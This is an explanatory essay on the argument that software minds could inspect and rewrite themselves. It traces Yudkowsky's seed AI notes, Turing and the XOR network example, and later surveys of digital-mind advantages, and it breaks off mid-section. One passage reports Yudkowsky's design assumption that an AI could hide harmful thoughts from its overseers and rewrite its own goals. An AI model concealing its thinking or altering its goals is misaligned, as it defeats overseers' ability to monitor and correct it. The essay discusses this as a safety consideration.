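# Introspective access and an editable design as claimed advantages of digital minds over brains

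## What it means for a mind to read and redesign itself

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Programmers might write one from scratch, or they might copy one from a brain by simulating that brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the original does. This kind of copying, called whole brain emulation or uploading, is still hypothetical. Lists of the advantages of digital minds over brains tend to include speed and easy duplication, and some also include introspective access and an editable design. Introspective access is a mind's ability to obtain true information about its own workings from the inside. A design is editable if someone can change a chosen part of it and foresee the effects.

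The claim joining these two advantages is that a mind made of software could obtain a full description of itself, understand it, rewrite it into a better design, and then repeat the process with its improved abilities. Humans cannot do this with their brains because they have no way to inspect their own neurons or rewire them according to a plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, developed this claim between 1998 and 2002. In *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), he announced a set of notes on how to design "self-enhancing intelligences". In *Re: AI* (1999), a message to an email list, he took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification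 and recursive self-improvement. As an example of what people lack, he noted that they can remember a birthday party but not their hippocampus (a part of the brain that helps to form memories) encoding it.

Recursive self-improvement happens when a system improves itself in a way that makes it better at making further improvements. A program can improve itself without getting better at improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that speeds up other programs and that somebody then runs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the next 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Yampolskiy also points out that a system that replaced most of its own code would in effect be building a different system. A related case is a successor, a new model that an existing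 model helps to design or train, rather than an edited version of the existing one.

### One rule, written twice

Yudkowsky's 1999 definition relies heavily on the term "source code", which means instructions that people or machines write and can read. But in a neural network, the kind of system behind today's leading AI models, most of the ability lies outside the source code, as a very small example can show.

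Take the rule "output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise output 0". Logicians call it XOR, for "exclusive or". In the programming language Python it takes one line, in which the sign `!=` means "is not equal to":

`output = 1 if x != y else 0`

Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, a technical report from the University of Stirling, examined a neural network that computes the same rule. Its architecture, which is to say the number of its units and the pattern of connections between them, is simple. Two inputs feed two "hidden" units, which feed one output unit. Every unit does the same sum. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a number, adds the results, subtracts a threshold, and passes the total *s* through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1. Two multipliers and a threshold for each of three units make nine numbers. One set that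 works is this:

−5, −5, −7; −5, −5, 0.5; 13, −37, 6

The group before the first semicolon belongs to the left hidden unit, the middle group to the right hidden unit and the last group to the output unit, with the threshold at the end of each group. These nine numbers are the network's weights (Bland counts the thresholds among them). In general, weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets and that hold most of what the network can do. Activations are the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes one particular input. Weights stay put from one input to the next, while activations change every time:

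| Inputs x, y | Left hidden unit | Right hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.999 | 0.378 | 0.001 |
| 0, 1 | 0.881 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| 1, 0 | 0.881 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| 1, 1 | 0.047 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

The outputs are close enough to 0, 1, 1, 0 that Bland accepts the network as a solution. The line of Python and the nine numbers are both easy to copy and edit. But someone who knows a little Python can see at once what the line does, and can't tell what the network does by looking at the nine numbers.

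Even a sensible reading of the numbers can give the wrong answer. A reader might treat each unit as a switch that is on when its sum reaches zero and off otherwise. The left hidden unit would then be on unless both inputs are 1, and the right hidden unit would never be on, so the network should compute "not both" and output 1 when both inputs are 0. It outputs 0 instead, because the right hidden unit is only partly off for that input, at 0.378, and the weight of −37 turns this leftover signal into about −14, which is enough to hold the output down. If the unit were a switch that was already off, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 3 would change nothing. But the change raises the output for 0, 0 from 0.001 to 0.995, and the network then does compute "not both".

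A part of a system is legible if someone who inspects it can tell what it does and predict what changing it will do. The Python line is more legible than the list of numbers, but the difference is one of degree. Four inputs and half a page of arithmetic are enough to work out the network completely, and Bland also gives a version that a person can read directly, with weights of −1, −1, −1.5; 1, 1, 0.5; 1, 1, 1.5. If the units act as switches, the left unit computes "not both", the right unit "at least one", and the output unit "and". This version also works with the smooth curve if every number is multiplied by 100. Source code can be opaque too, sometimes deliberately. Yampolskiy mentions programs that scramble their own code to prevent reverse-engineering.

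Training, though, does not favour the readable version. The usual method, back-propagation, compares the network's output on an example with the correct answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the weights settle. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but do not directly specify what the other layers do. Even for XOR, Bland tested many millions of settings and found that the ones that work fall into sixteen separate regions, with no path of working settings from one region to another. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) returned to this same nine-parameter network because nobody can follow in full detail how a modern network, with billions of neurons, learns and functions. Interpretability research tries to work out what the weights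 and activations of trained networks are doing.

A neural network has source code that carries out its arithmetic, but the same code can compute "and" or "or" depending on nine stored numbers, and you can't tell which from the code alone. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a message to an email list, Yudkowsky distinguished a mind's deliberate changes to its "cognitive content" from its deliberate changes to its source code. The nine numbers don't fit neatly into either category, because they are stored data, like content, but determine what the machine does, like code. Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, also come with a scaffold, the ordinary program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold is source code, so a model that can write programs may be able to read and rewrite it without understanding any of its own weights.

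### Turing's two observations

The founding paper of the subject, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), discusses machines that both examine and modify themselves. Turing answers the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought by arguing that a machine can be its own subject matter, just as an equation is the subject matter of a machine solving it. Such a machine might help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its structure. It might also observe the results of its behaviour and revise its programs to serve some purpose better. Turing called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". The idea of seed AI mainly adds that the process repeats.

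Turing suggests that instead of programming an adult mind, one might program something like a child's mind and educate it. The machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it, he writes, though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. He contrasts this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which he says takes a struggle to achieve. He does not ask whether the educated machine would understand its own workings any better than its teacher does.

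Turing asks how a machine's rules can change at all if they are supposed to describe everything the machine will ever do. He answers that learning changes only temporary rules, while the underlying ones stay fixed. In a neural network, the fixed rules would be the program that does the calculations, and the temporary ones would be the weights. He expected an experimenter to improve the child-machine's original structure faster than evolution could, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to cure it. But he expected the teacher's ignorance of what happens inside the machine to be greatest in its later education, so causes would be harder to trace in what the machine had learned than in what people had written.

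### Access, understanding and permission

Saying that a digital mind "can read its own code" conflates three things that don't always go together: access to the bits that make it up, understanding of them, and permission to overwrite them.

Being software does not by itself give a mind access to its own weights. A neural network that computes XOR, for example, receives only two digits as input, so it can't read its nine weights unless an outside program feeds them in. A language model also needs an outside program to do this, and its scaffold may or may not include a tool that opens the file of weights.

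Two days after Yudkowsky's message defining seed AI, Rob Harris, a member of the list, asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand" and what the word meant. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, replied with a link to a section of his design notes. His 2002 paper treats the question more carefully, supposing minds that already have physical access to their own code and ranking them by how much of it they understand. The lowest-ranked mind can rearrange its code without affecting the underlying method, as compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) already do when they make a program run faster. Yudkowsky says that this is not understanding "in any real sense". A whole brain emulation might start even lower, with a complete file of itself but no idea what any entry in it was for.

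A system can have permission to modify itself without understanding how it works. Computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection are an example, and Yampolskiy puts them in the lowest of his three classes, self-modification that produces no improvement. Permission can also be partial. Yampolskiy reports a proposal by Nivel and colleagues that uses the term "bounded autonomy" for systems that are not allowed to modify some of their own elements.

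### Five tasks

Even a mind with access, understanding and permission would have to obtain and read its own description, report on its processing as it runs, make a chosen change, test changes, and pass a good change on. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

A digital mind that reads its own description is reading its stored code, architecture and weights, which somebody else could read while the mind was switched off. A report on its own processing has to describe its activations. For the inputs 1 and 0, a true report from the XOR network would have to convey that the left hidden unit's activation was 0.881 and the right one's was 0.004, which the output of 0.995 doesn't include.

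A digital mind's report on its own states would be interesting if it drew on privileged access, meaning information about those states that an outside observer given the same inputs and outputs would lack. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to a new number. A machine that could accurately report the steps of that program would tell its users something new, while one that guessed at its workings from its past replies would know no more than they did.

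The Python line is easy to change deliberately. Replacing `!=` with `==` reverses the rule. Reversing the signs of the network's last three numbers has the same effect, since every output becomes 1 minus what it was. Someone who knows the formula can do this without knowing what the hidden units do, but few useful edits are this easy, as the threshold of the right hidden unit showed. The common alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on new examples. It adjusts the weights until the behaviour fits, without anyone choosing what each weight does.

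Four trials are enough to test the XOR network completely. Testing Turing's Manchester program on every input would take more than half a billion years at two seconds a number. A general-purpose mind has no complete list of inputs to test. Yampolskiy adds that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement at all.

Software copies exactly, so a change is easy to pass on if the whole set of weights goes to a machine with the same architecture. Moving only the improved part is harder. For example, the version of Bland's hand-set network multiplied by 100 and a network from the −5, −5, 0.5 group both compute XOR. But if the right hidden unit of the first is replaced with the right hidden unit of the second, the hybrid outputs 0 for all four inputs.

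## The seed AI argument, 1998 to 2002

The argument began as a reply to Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who had questioned whether an AI as capable as a human would lead to one more capable than any human. In *Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls trying to list everything that would affect such an AI's path and realising that the list needed its own page. The page was 210 kilobytes long when about half complete, and its alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs".

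The seed AI argument combined two older ideas, self-improvement and machine introspection. Yudkowsky credits the statistician I. J. Good with the term "intelligence explosion", for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, advocated machine introspection. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argued that a robot doing ordinary tasks would need facts about its own state of mind. For example, it will often have to conclude that nothing in its memory settles a question and that it must look elsewhere. He also sketched parts of a logical language for recording such facts. He thought robots could do without some features of human consciousness, and that some abilities people lack had already proved feasible and useful in limited settings. But he wrote that programs with much introspective consciousness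 "do not yet exist".

Yudkowsky wanted introspection to help a machine rewrite itself, whereas McCarthy had wanted it to help a robot reason about the world. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to keep redesigning itself until it either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to start with an AI "initially dumber than human" and to finish by 2010, or preferably 2005. He chose these dates to get ahead of nanotechnological weapons and said they were not the most likely ones, and no seed AI was built by either date.

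Yudkowsky (2000) released a second version of the notes, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in May 2000 and announced it with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. The fullest statement of the argument is the last part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007.

### What evolution left undone

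The 2002 argument starts with the difference between evolution and design. Mutations happen one at a time and alter the lowest level of the genetic material, and selection tests only the whole organism. A designer can plan several changes together, test a single part, and make changes that will only be useful later. Yudkowsky sums this up by saying that evolution "never refactors its code". Refactoring a program means reorganising it without changing what it does, usually to make later changes easier.

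His example is the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in codons, which are groups of three bases. The four kinds of base give 64 possible codons, but these stand for only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. An engineer might make new proteins possible by reassigning a spare codon to a twenty-first amino acid. But a mutation that did this would at once alter every protein whose gene used that codon, and a complex organism would not survive. The change would be safe only if millions of other mutations simultaneously replaced the codon with a synonym throughout the genome. Someone editing a document would make the replacements first, with a search-and-replace, and then change the meaning.

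The genetic code has exceptions. Human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own tiny genome and read one of the standard stop codons as an amino acid. That genome codes for only thirteen proteins, so changing a codon's meaning could disrupt much less. This fits Yudkowsky's reasoning that the code is hard to change because so many things depend on it.

Dependencies also slow the evolution of anything with many parts. Yudkowsky imagines separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each carried independently by 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. So a new part can spread only when the parts it relies on are already common, and evolution builds complex organs by adding to existing parts.

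He then applies this to the mind, where deliberate thought is the most recent addition to a brain whose older systems evolved without it. Modern humans have existed for perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he considers long enough for evolution to adjust the strength of existing traits but not really to build complicated new machinery. Half joking, he suggests that people can't reprogram their own neurons because nobody was writing programs until very recently.

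As a result, people can think thoughts about thoughts but not about individual neurons. He says we also lack access to several processes well above the level of neurons, such as how we form the core of a concept, allocate attention, move from one thought to the next, lay down memories and strengthen skills. We can't notice these processes as they happen, form beliefs about them by observing them, or deliberately change them. The designers of an artificial mind would know from the start that it was going to deliberate, so they could build in access to all of these processes.

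This is a plausible account of why brains are hard to inspect from the inside, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build a mind without the problem. Neural network training also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the contrast between evolution and deliberate design. Back-propagation adjusts all the weights together, which mutation can't do, but nobody plans the adjustments, and nothing in the procedure makes the result easy for a later designer to work with.

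### What looking inside would involve

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) reprints the advantages he had listed in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. One is "self-observation", the ability to record a module of the mind as it runs, play the recording back in slow motion, and trace which thought caused which. Another is "conscious learning", the ability to construct or debug a concept, memory or skill deliberately instead of leaving this to automatic processes. He saw no sharp border between conscious learning and editing one's own code.

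The 2002 paper describes a more modest form of self-knowledge through an imaginary AI called Aisa, which can detect when it is using a particular heuristic, or rule of thumb. Aisa notices when it tends to use the heuristic and with what results, and so learns to predict when it will use it again. It may then notice that giving more computing power to some process produces useful thoughts in certain situations, and start giving it more power deliberately. Yudkowsky thinks that at this point Aisa could legitimately say "Aisa is using heuristic X". Saying "I am using heuristic X" requires more, because a mind planning what to do next has to treat its own future actions as decisions, whereas it can only predict the actions of another AI, even a similar one.

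Aisa learns about itself by observing the effects of its own workings, without ever reading its source code. A person might similarly notice that they think better in the morning, but Aisa can observe more and has more control over the result. A mind that nobody could read line by line could therefore introspect in the same way, if it could observe its own internal events.

### How an improvement changes the improver

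The argument's last step concerns what happens once the AI begins to make changes. Yudkowsky distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a process improves the material it works on but stays the same itself. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, improving the material also improves the process.

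If an AI rewrites the part of itself that retrieves memories, it becomes a partial cause of that part, along with its programmers. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it may be able to improve its memory system again. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this self-encapsulation, and he doesn't assume that it will lead to runaway improvement. The second round may not enable a third, and if the AI has rewritten only a few small parts, the effect will be small compared with the programmers' own work.

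If each improvement makes possible further improvements *r* times its size, a first gain of 1 leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Yampolskiy's program that speeds itself up by 20% and then by 3% has an *r* of 0.15, so it would gain about 24% in all. For a mind, *r* could also change along the way, because the mind making the improvements is changing. Yudkowsky compares the process to a row of dominoes and asks whether one falling domino would topple one more, a handful, or the whole row. He admits he has no idea at what level of ability the whole row would fall.

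### The ten advantages

The 2002 paper lists ten advantages that "minds-in-general" probably have, at least potentially, over human minds. Yudkowsky chose the term to separate the question of what kinds of mind are possible from the question of whether anyone could build one. The last column of the table marks where he mentions introspection or rewriting.

| Advantage | What Yudkowsky had in mind | Introspection or rewriting? |
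|---|---|---|
| New sensory modalities | New senses, above all one for program code | Indirectly: the sense would help with programming |
| Blending of deliberate and automatic processes | Doing simple deliberate thinking at high speed, and adding newly written functions to one's own deliberation | Rewriting |
| Better support for introspective perception and manipulation | Noticing and altering concept formation, attention, memory and skills | Both |
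| Adding and absorbing new hardware | Growing by buying or renting more computers | Neither |
| Agglomerativity | Sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly between AIs, or combining them into one | Neither |
| Hardware with different strengths | Exact arithmetic, perfect saving of data, and records of each step a program takes | Introspection, through those records |
| Massive serialism | Billions of steps in sequence each second, against about 200 for a neuron | Neither |
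| Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Not being stuck with drives that once helped ancestors to reproduce | Rewriting, in his example of what people would change |
| Everything evolution didn't think of | Designs that evolution had no gradual path to | Neither |
| Recursive self-enhancement | Improvements that make further improvements easier | Rewriting |

Only the third item is mainly about introspective access. Four items need neither introspection nor rewriting, so an AI that knew nothing about its own workings could still run faster than a brain, spread to more machines and share skills with other AIs. The tenth item depends on the rest, because whatever makes the AI a better programmer could help it rewrite itself. Editing can also matter without increasing intelligence. Yudkowsky says that if people could rewrite their own source code, they would enjoy the treadmill and turn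 down their boredom when doing their taxes.

### A sense for code

The first item in the table is the most unusual part of the proposal. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a sense for programs, which he called a "codic cortex" or "codic modality". People evolved to see objects and faces but have no equivalent sense for programs. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter who has no visual cortex (the part of the brain that handles sight) and has to place one pixel at a time.

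Yudkowsky's model was human vision, as the neuroscientist David Marr had described it. In Marr's account, the visual system turns a flat image into a representation of solid objects through stages that extract increasingly complex features. One intermediate stage is the "2½-D" representation. Yudkowsky wrote in June 1999 that AI needed "2.5D code", because code was an AI's native environment.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, explains the idea with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human programmer reads it line by line, uses knowledge of what each line should do to work out the larger structures, such as the search through possible moves, and then concludes that the program plays tic-tac-toe. Any step in this reasoning may be wrong, and then the program has a bug. In all but very small programs, the programmer also loses track of the details and starts to reason about what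 the code is supposed to do instead of what is there. An AI with a codic cortex would see the entire program and its higher-level features at once, as far as its working memory allowed. It could then form a concept of the program's overall shape, and then imagine other code that would fit it.

The codic cortex would perceive features in code much as the eye picks out edges between light and dark areas. For example, it would register a missing check for null pointers before the AI had thought about whether the omission mattered. A pointer is the address of data in memory, and a program that follows a null pointer, which leads nowhere, will usually crash. One way to produce such perceptions would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what the line does.

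Yudkowsky used "codic cortex" strictly, to mean a sense for perceiving code. A compiler shares some functions with a codic cortex, as a video game does with a visual cortex, but a compiler isn't a sense. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, examines individual boards without noticing patterns that recur across its whole search, whereas Kasparov notices patterns using concepts he has formed about what he sees. A sense exists to supply a larger mind with material for concepts, so a codic cortex would be helpless on its own, and it would perceive code but not write it.

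In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky proposes a harder test. A program can compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, either by calling itself on smaller cases or by looping and keeping a running pair of numbers. The two versions look quite different, and he asks what features a codic modality would have to extract for the AI to perceive them as "the same piece of code".

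In April 1999 Yudkowsky expected that an AI with a codic modality, a sense for code, could outprogram the entire human race even if it were only a "coder drone" that couldn't design a large program or direct others. Three years later he claimed only that such an AI might beat a human at programming before it matched human intelligence in general.

In the LessWrong discussion *sensory modality for code*, one participant objects to the idea because optimally efficient compiled code is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is shorter than the code itself. If a sense works by finding regularities, it would find none in such code. But the objector concedes that real programs fall well short of this limit. A typical web browser's compiled code would probably compress to about half its size, and source code is highly compressible. The code that people would write for an AI would presumably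 be full of regularities too.

Extending the idea from written code to weights is a more serious difficulty. Programmers already know how to recognise and name missing null checks and search trees. Running each hidden unit of Bland's nine-number XOR network on every input gives its activations, but these alone don't show that raising one threshold would turn the rule into "not both". The 2002 paper suggests that the codic modality might interpret a simple teaching language, the languages used inside the AI's own thought processes, the language its programmers wrote it in, and machine code, but it doesn't list trained weights. Yet Yudkowsky had written in June 2000 that his approach was "agnostic" about which layers of the mind people would write as code and which the AI would learn. The design therefore allowed for learned abilities but didn't include a sense that could read them.

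### Four epochs of self-understanding

The 2002 paper ranks minds by how well they understand their own code, in four stages it calls epochs. Minds at each higher stage have more "holonic" understanding, meaning a grasp of how parts make up wholes that are themselves parts of something larger. The part of an AI that retrieves concepts from memory can illustrate all four stages.

In the first epoch, the compiler's level, the AI can only make the retrieval code run faster. In the second, it has a simple understanding of what a piece of code is for. A stack, for example, is a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item first. The AI knows that two stacks do the same job even if they store their contents differently, so it could replace one with the other. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work this out by itself.

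In the third epoch, the AI can connect its algorithms with simple measures of how well it thinks, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept and how useful the concept is. It can therefore invent and test a new retrieval method. In the fourth, it has a theory of its own intelligence and can trace a connection from an abstract idea of what intelligence is, through its introspective knowledge of how it thinks, down to its source code and stored data. This would allow it to invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit that process into the rest of the system.

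Yudkowsky attaches the same caution to both of the later epochs. An AI that can invent algorithms may invent bad ones, or ones worse than its programmers would have written. So he measures the AI's contribution to its own development on a separate scale. At the bottom, the AI is no more useful than a compiler. At the top, it makes the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, but less well or more slowly. He deliberately ends the scale there, but notes that the obvious next stages would be to equal the programmers and then surpass them.

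None of this explains how an AI could be sure that a new version of itself was better. One possibility is to prove it, as a Gödel machine would. This theoretical program rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will help, and LessWrong's *Seed AI* presents it as a rigorous specification of a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's epochs rely on invention and testing instead.

### What the argument concedes

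Yudkowsky grants that people are generally intelligent and existing AIs are not. People also have an enormous base of evolved complexity, years of experience of the world, and about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) working in parallel. He thinks the brain probably has more raw computing power than any computer of the time, if each signal across a synapse counts as one arithmetic operation. The brain also has built-in support for recognising and completing patterns, which could take a great deal of computation to simulate. Evolution has probably refined the simpler levels of the mind more than a reasonably sized team of programmers could, and human minds have a long record of working.

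He then lists what ordinary computer programs do better than people. They don't get bored, they don't make mistakes from distraction or a short memory, they perform long sequences of simple steps much faster, and people can configure them completely. But he warns that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell, and the complexity that matters exists at a much higher level.

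The fourth of those advantages is complete configurability, which is close to an editable design. By Yudkowsky's account, then, an AI does not get an editable mind just by being software, any more than a biologist understands a person just by understanding cells. Somebody has to design the higher levels so that they can be inspected and changed. In his list of ten, Yudkowsky writes that minds in general could "probably" have better support for introspection, but he leaves it to be shown whether particular AI designs would.

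Yudkowsky also knew that some AI systems were opaque even to themselves. *Creating Friendly AI* includes a table of safe and unsafe assumptions for designing an AI that has to stay benevolent. It lists relying on "self-opaque neural nets" to prevent an AI from rewriting its goals as unsafe. The safe course is to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can change it in any way. Relying on observing the AI's thinking is also unsafe, and Yudkowsky advises designers to assume that the AI could probably hide harmful thoughts from them. These are worst-case assumptions chosen for safety, so they are not evidence that self-knowledge would be easy to achieve.

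Yudkowsky also did not see seed AI as a shortcut to intelligence. He expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself, and only where the programmers had supplied clear measures of success. In February 2002 he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement, and 10% into making it friendly. The first milestones in Yudkowsky (2001), *Milestones for GISAI*, were correspondingly modest. The parts should first work separately, then together produce one thought that the programmers had planned in every detail.

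### Would full knowledge of the brain do as well?

A natural objection is that an AI may not gain much from knowing its own source code. Even if neuroscientists knew everything about the brain, they would still have to improve it with drugs, surgery and training, which have severe limits. Why should an AI with full knowledge of itself do any better?

The 2002 paper replies to this kind of scepticism without mentioning introspection. Suppose that people build an AI and, by solving many programming problems, improve it until it is roughly as intelligent as they are. It can then solve the problems that people can solve, so it should be able to take over the work of improving its code. Yudkowsky calls it "biological chauvinism" to think that it never could. Like its programmers, the AI needs only access to the files and enough skill to work on them.

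I don't see a good way for a sceptic to reject this reply outright, but it establishes less than the seed AI argument needs. An AI equal to one programmer adds one programmer to the team, unless it is also faster or can run as many copies. It also inherits its designers' methods and their limitations. If they wrote its mind in code they understood, it can learn to understand that code too. But if they trained a network they couldn't read, an AI that matches them can train another network, and it might know as little about its own weights as they did.

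The comparison with the brain also leaves out the difference between knowing how a mind is built and being able to change it. A surgeon with a perfect map of a brain couldn't adjust a million chosen synapses, whereas a program can alter a million chosen numbers in a file. Many drugs can't get from the blood into the brain, but someone working on a whole brain emulation could apply a drug's effect directly to the simulated neurons. This is a real advantage of digital minds, for an emulated human as much as for a seed AI, but it doesn't settle which numbers to alter.

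A programmer asked to improve a program would much rather have its source code than a dump of the computer's memory while the program runs. The dump may contain all the facts about what the program is doing, but the source code is organised into parts that somebody designed to be separate, often with names that explain them. A complete map of a brain would be more like the dump, and so is a file of weights. The objection from equal knowledge is therefore weak against an AI whose abilities people wrote as source code, but much stronger against one whose abilities lie in its weights.

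Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, raised a related objection in 2006. He saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, because human discoveries such as recursion and the axiomatic method improve thinking itself, and people pass them on through language. He also argued that an intelligent system could keep a simple, fixed top level, like an auctioneer who only compares bids, and become just as intelligent through improvements at lower levels. Yudkowsky replied that it made no difference which level made or received the improvement, so long as the AI could apply its whole intelligence to itself. On the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, he told Baum to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz. He argued that "the further down you reach, the more power", and that culture can teach people to use the brain they have but can't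 change its basic design.

By then Yudkowsky had softened some of his claims. He no longer said that a seed AI "is" strongly self-improving, only that he thought it should be possible to construct some minds that were, and he had stopped calling the growth of human culture exponential. His neuron example shows that brains are stuck with their hardware, but an AI can move to a faster chip without understanding how it thinks. Self-understanding matters for improving what he calls the firmware, the inherited organisation that makes a brain able to learn at all. He told Baum it was "a good bet" that this firmware could be improved as dramatically as the hardware was.

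## How later surveys changed the claim, 2010 to 2026

Yudkowsky listed his ten advantages in 2002 while arguing for an AI whose designers would build it to understand itself. Writers who listed the advantages of digital minds after 2010 mostly asked how far any digital mind might outdo people, whether it was programmed or copied from a brain. An emulated brain has no designer who could have made it readable, so a survey that covers both kinds of mind can't take self-understanding for granted.

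Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed seven advantages of digital minds in a 2012 paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covered the subject at much greater length. Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers that opposes building superintelligence, named six. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from matching a typical person to surpassing large groups of experts, also named six.

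In the table below, "yes" marks an advantage that has an item of its own in the list.

| Advantage | Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Sotala, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-understanding | No | As a condition of self-improvement | No | Only in the summing-up | No |
| Editing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a later discussion of recursive improvement |
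| New modules | No | Yes | Yes | As part of self-rewriting | No |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared memory or skills | No | Yes, as skills | Yes | Only as skills that come with a copy | Yes |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every list includes speed and copying, which don't require a mind to understand itself, but none includes self-understanding as an item. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Muehlhauser, Salamon, Sotala and Soares all worked for or with the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

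### What depends on being able to modify a mind

Sotala writes that a digital mind with access to its source code may change how it thinks, but must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Designers could make an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, easy to understand and modify. Such an AI might even read its own design documents. He expects uploads to find it harder to understand and modify themselves, especially if neuroscientists don't fully understand the brain when uploading becomes possible.

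He then names six advantages that rely "to differing degrees" on digital minds being easy to understand and modify: improved parallel power, overcoming biases, designing new mental modules, perfect co-operation, superior communication, and transfer of skills. The harder digital minds are to understand and modify, he says, the smaller these advantages become. He concludes more broadly that hardware advantages rely on hardware progressing and copying relies on having enough hardware to run the copies, but "nearly all of the others" rely on minds being sufficiently modifiable. The others would include improving one's own algorithms and changing one's own motivations, which aren't among the six but need modification most directly.

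Parallel power is a surprising member of the six because it looks like a matter of hardware. But extra processors only speed up work that can be split up. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors make the whole program 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. With 90% of the work parallel, 1,000 processors give a speedup of about 9.9, and the speedup stays below 10 however many are added. Sotala suggests that a mind might instead use extra processors to consider more things at once, as if it had a larger working memory. But someone would presumably have to redesign the mind first, and nobody may know how to do that for a mind copied from a brain.

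The degrees differ partly because some advantages can also be gained without understanding how the mind works. Someone could edit an upload's brain state to remove the neural effects of fatigue. Sotala, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, reports that they could instead save a copy of the upload while it was rested and return to that copy whenever the working one got tired. Similarly, copies might cooperate without anyone having to find and remove the neural basis of self-interest, if each accepted its own deletion so long as other copies survived. Transferring a single skill requires such understanding, because somebody has to separate the skill from the rest of the mind first.

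As evidence that better algorithms matter, Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. A factor of roughly 1,000 came from hardware and roughly 43,000 from algorithms. People made those algorithmic gains on a problem they could state exactly, in programs they could read, so the gains are weak evidence of how much a mind could improve abilities whose workings it can't read.

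Sotala also discusses Yudkowsky's proposal for a sense for code. He connects it with the software engineer Frederick Brooks's view that software is hard to work on partly because it is invisible, and any picture of a program can show only a small part of it.

A mind that can edit its own motives risks what Sotala calls wireheading, which is changing itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. He imagines an upload that ends its distress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want to undo the change.

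### Why a mind might be hard to understand

Sotala's condition could fail in more than one way. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that the local behaviour of a mind's interacting parts may be disconnected from the behaviour of the whole system. If so, it might be impossible to derive intelligent behaviour from mathematical rules.

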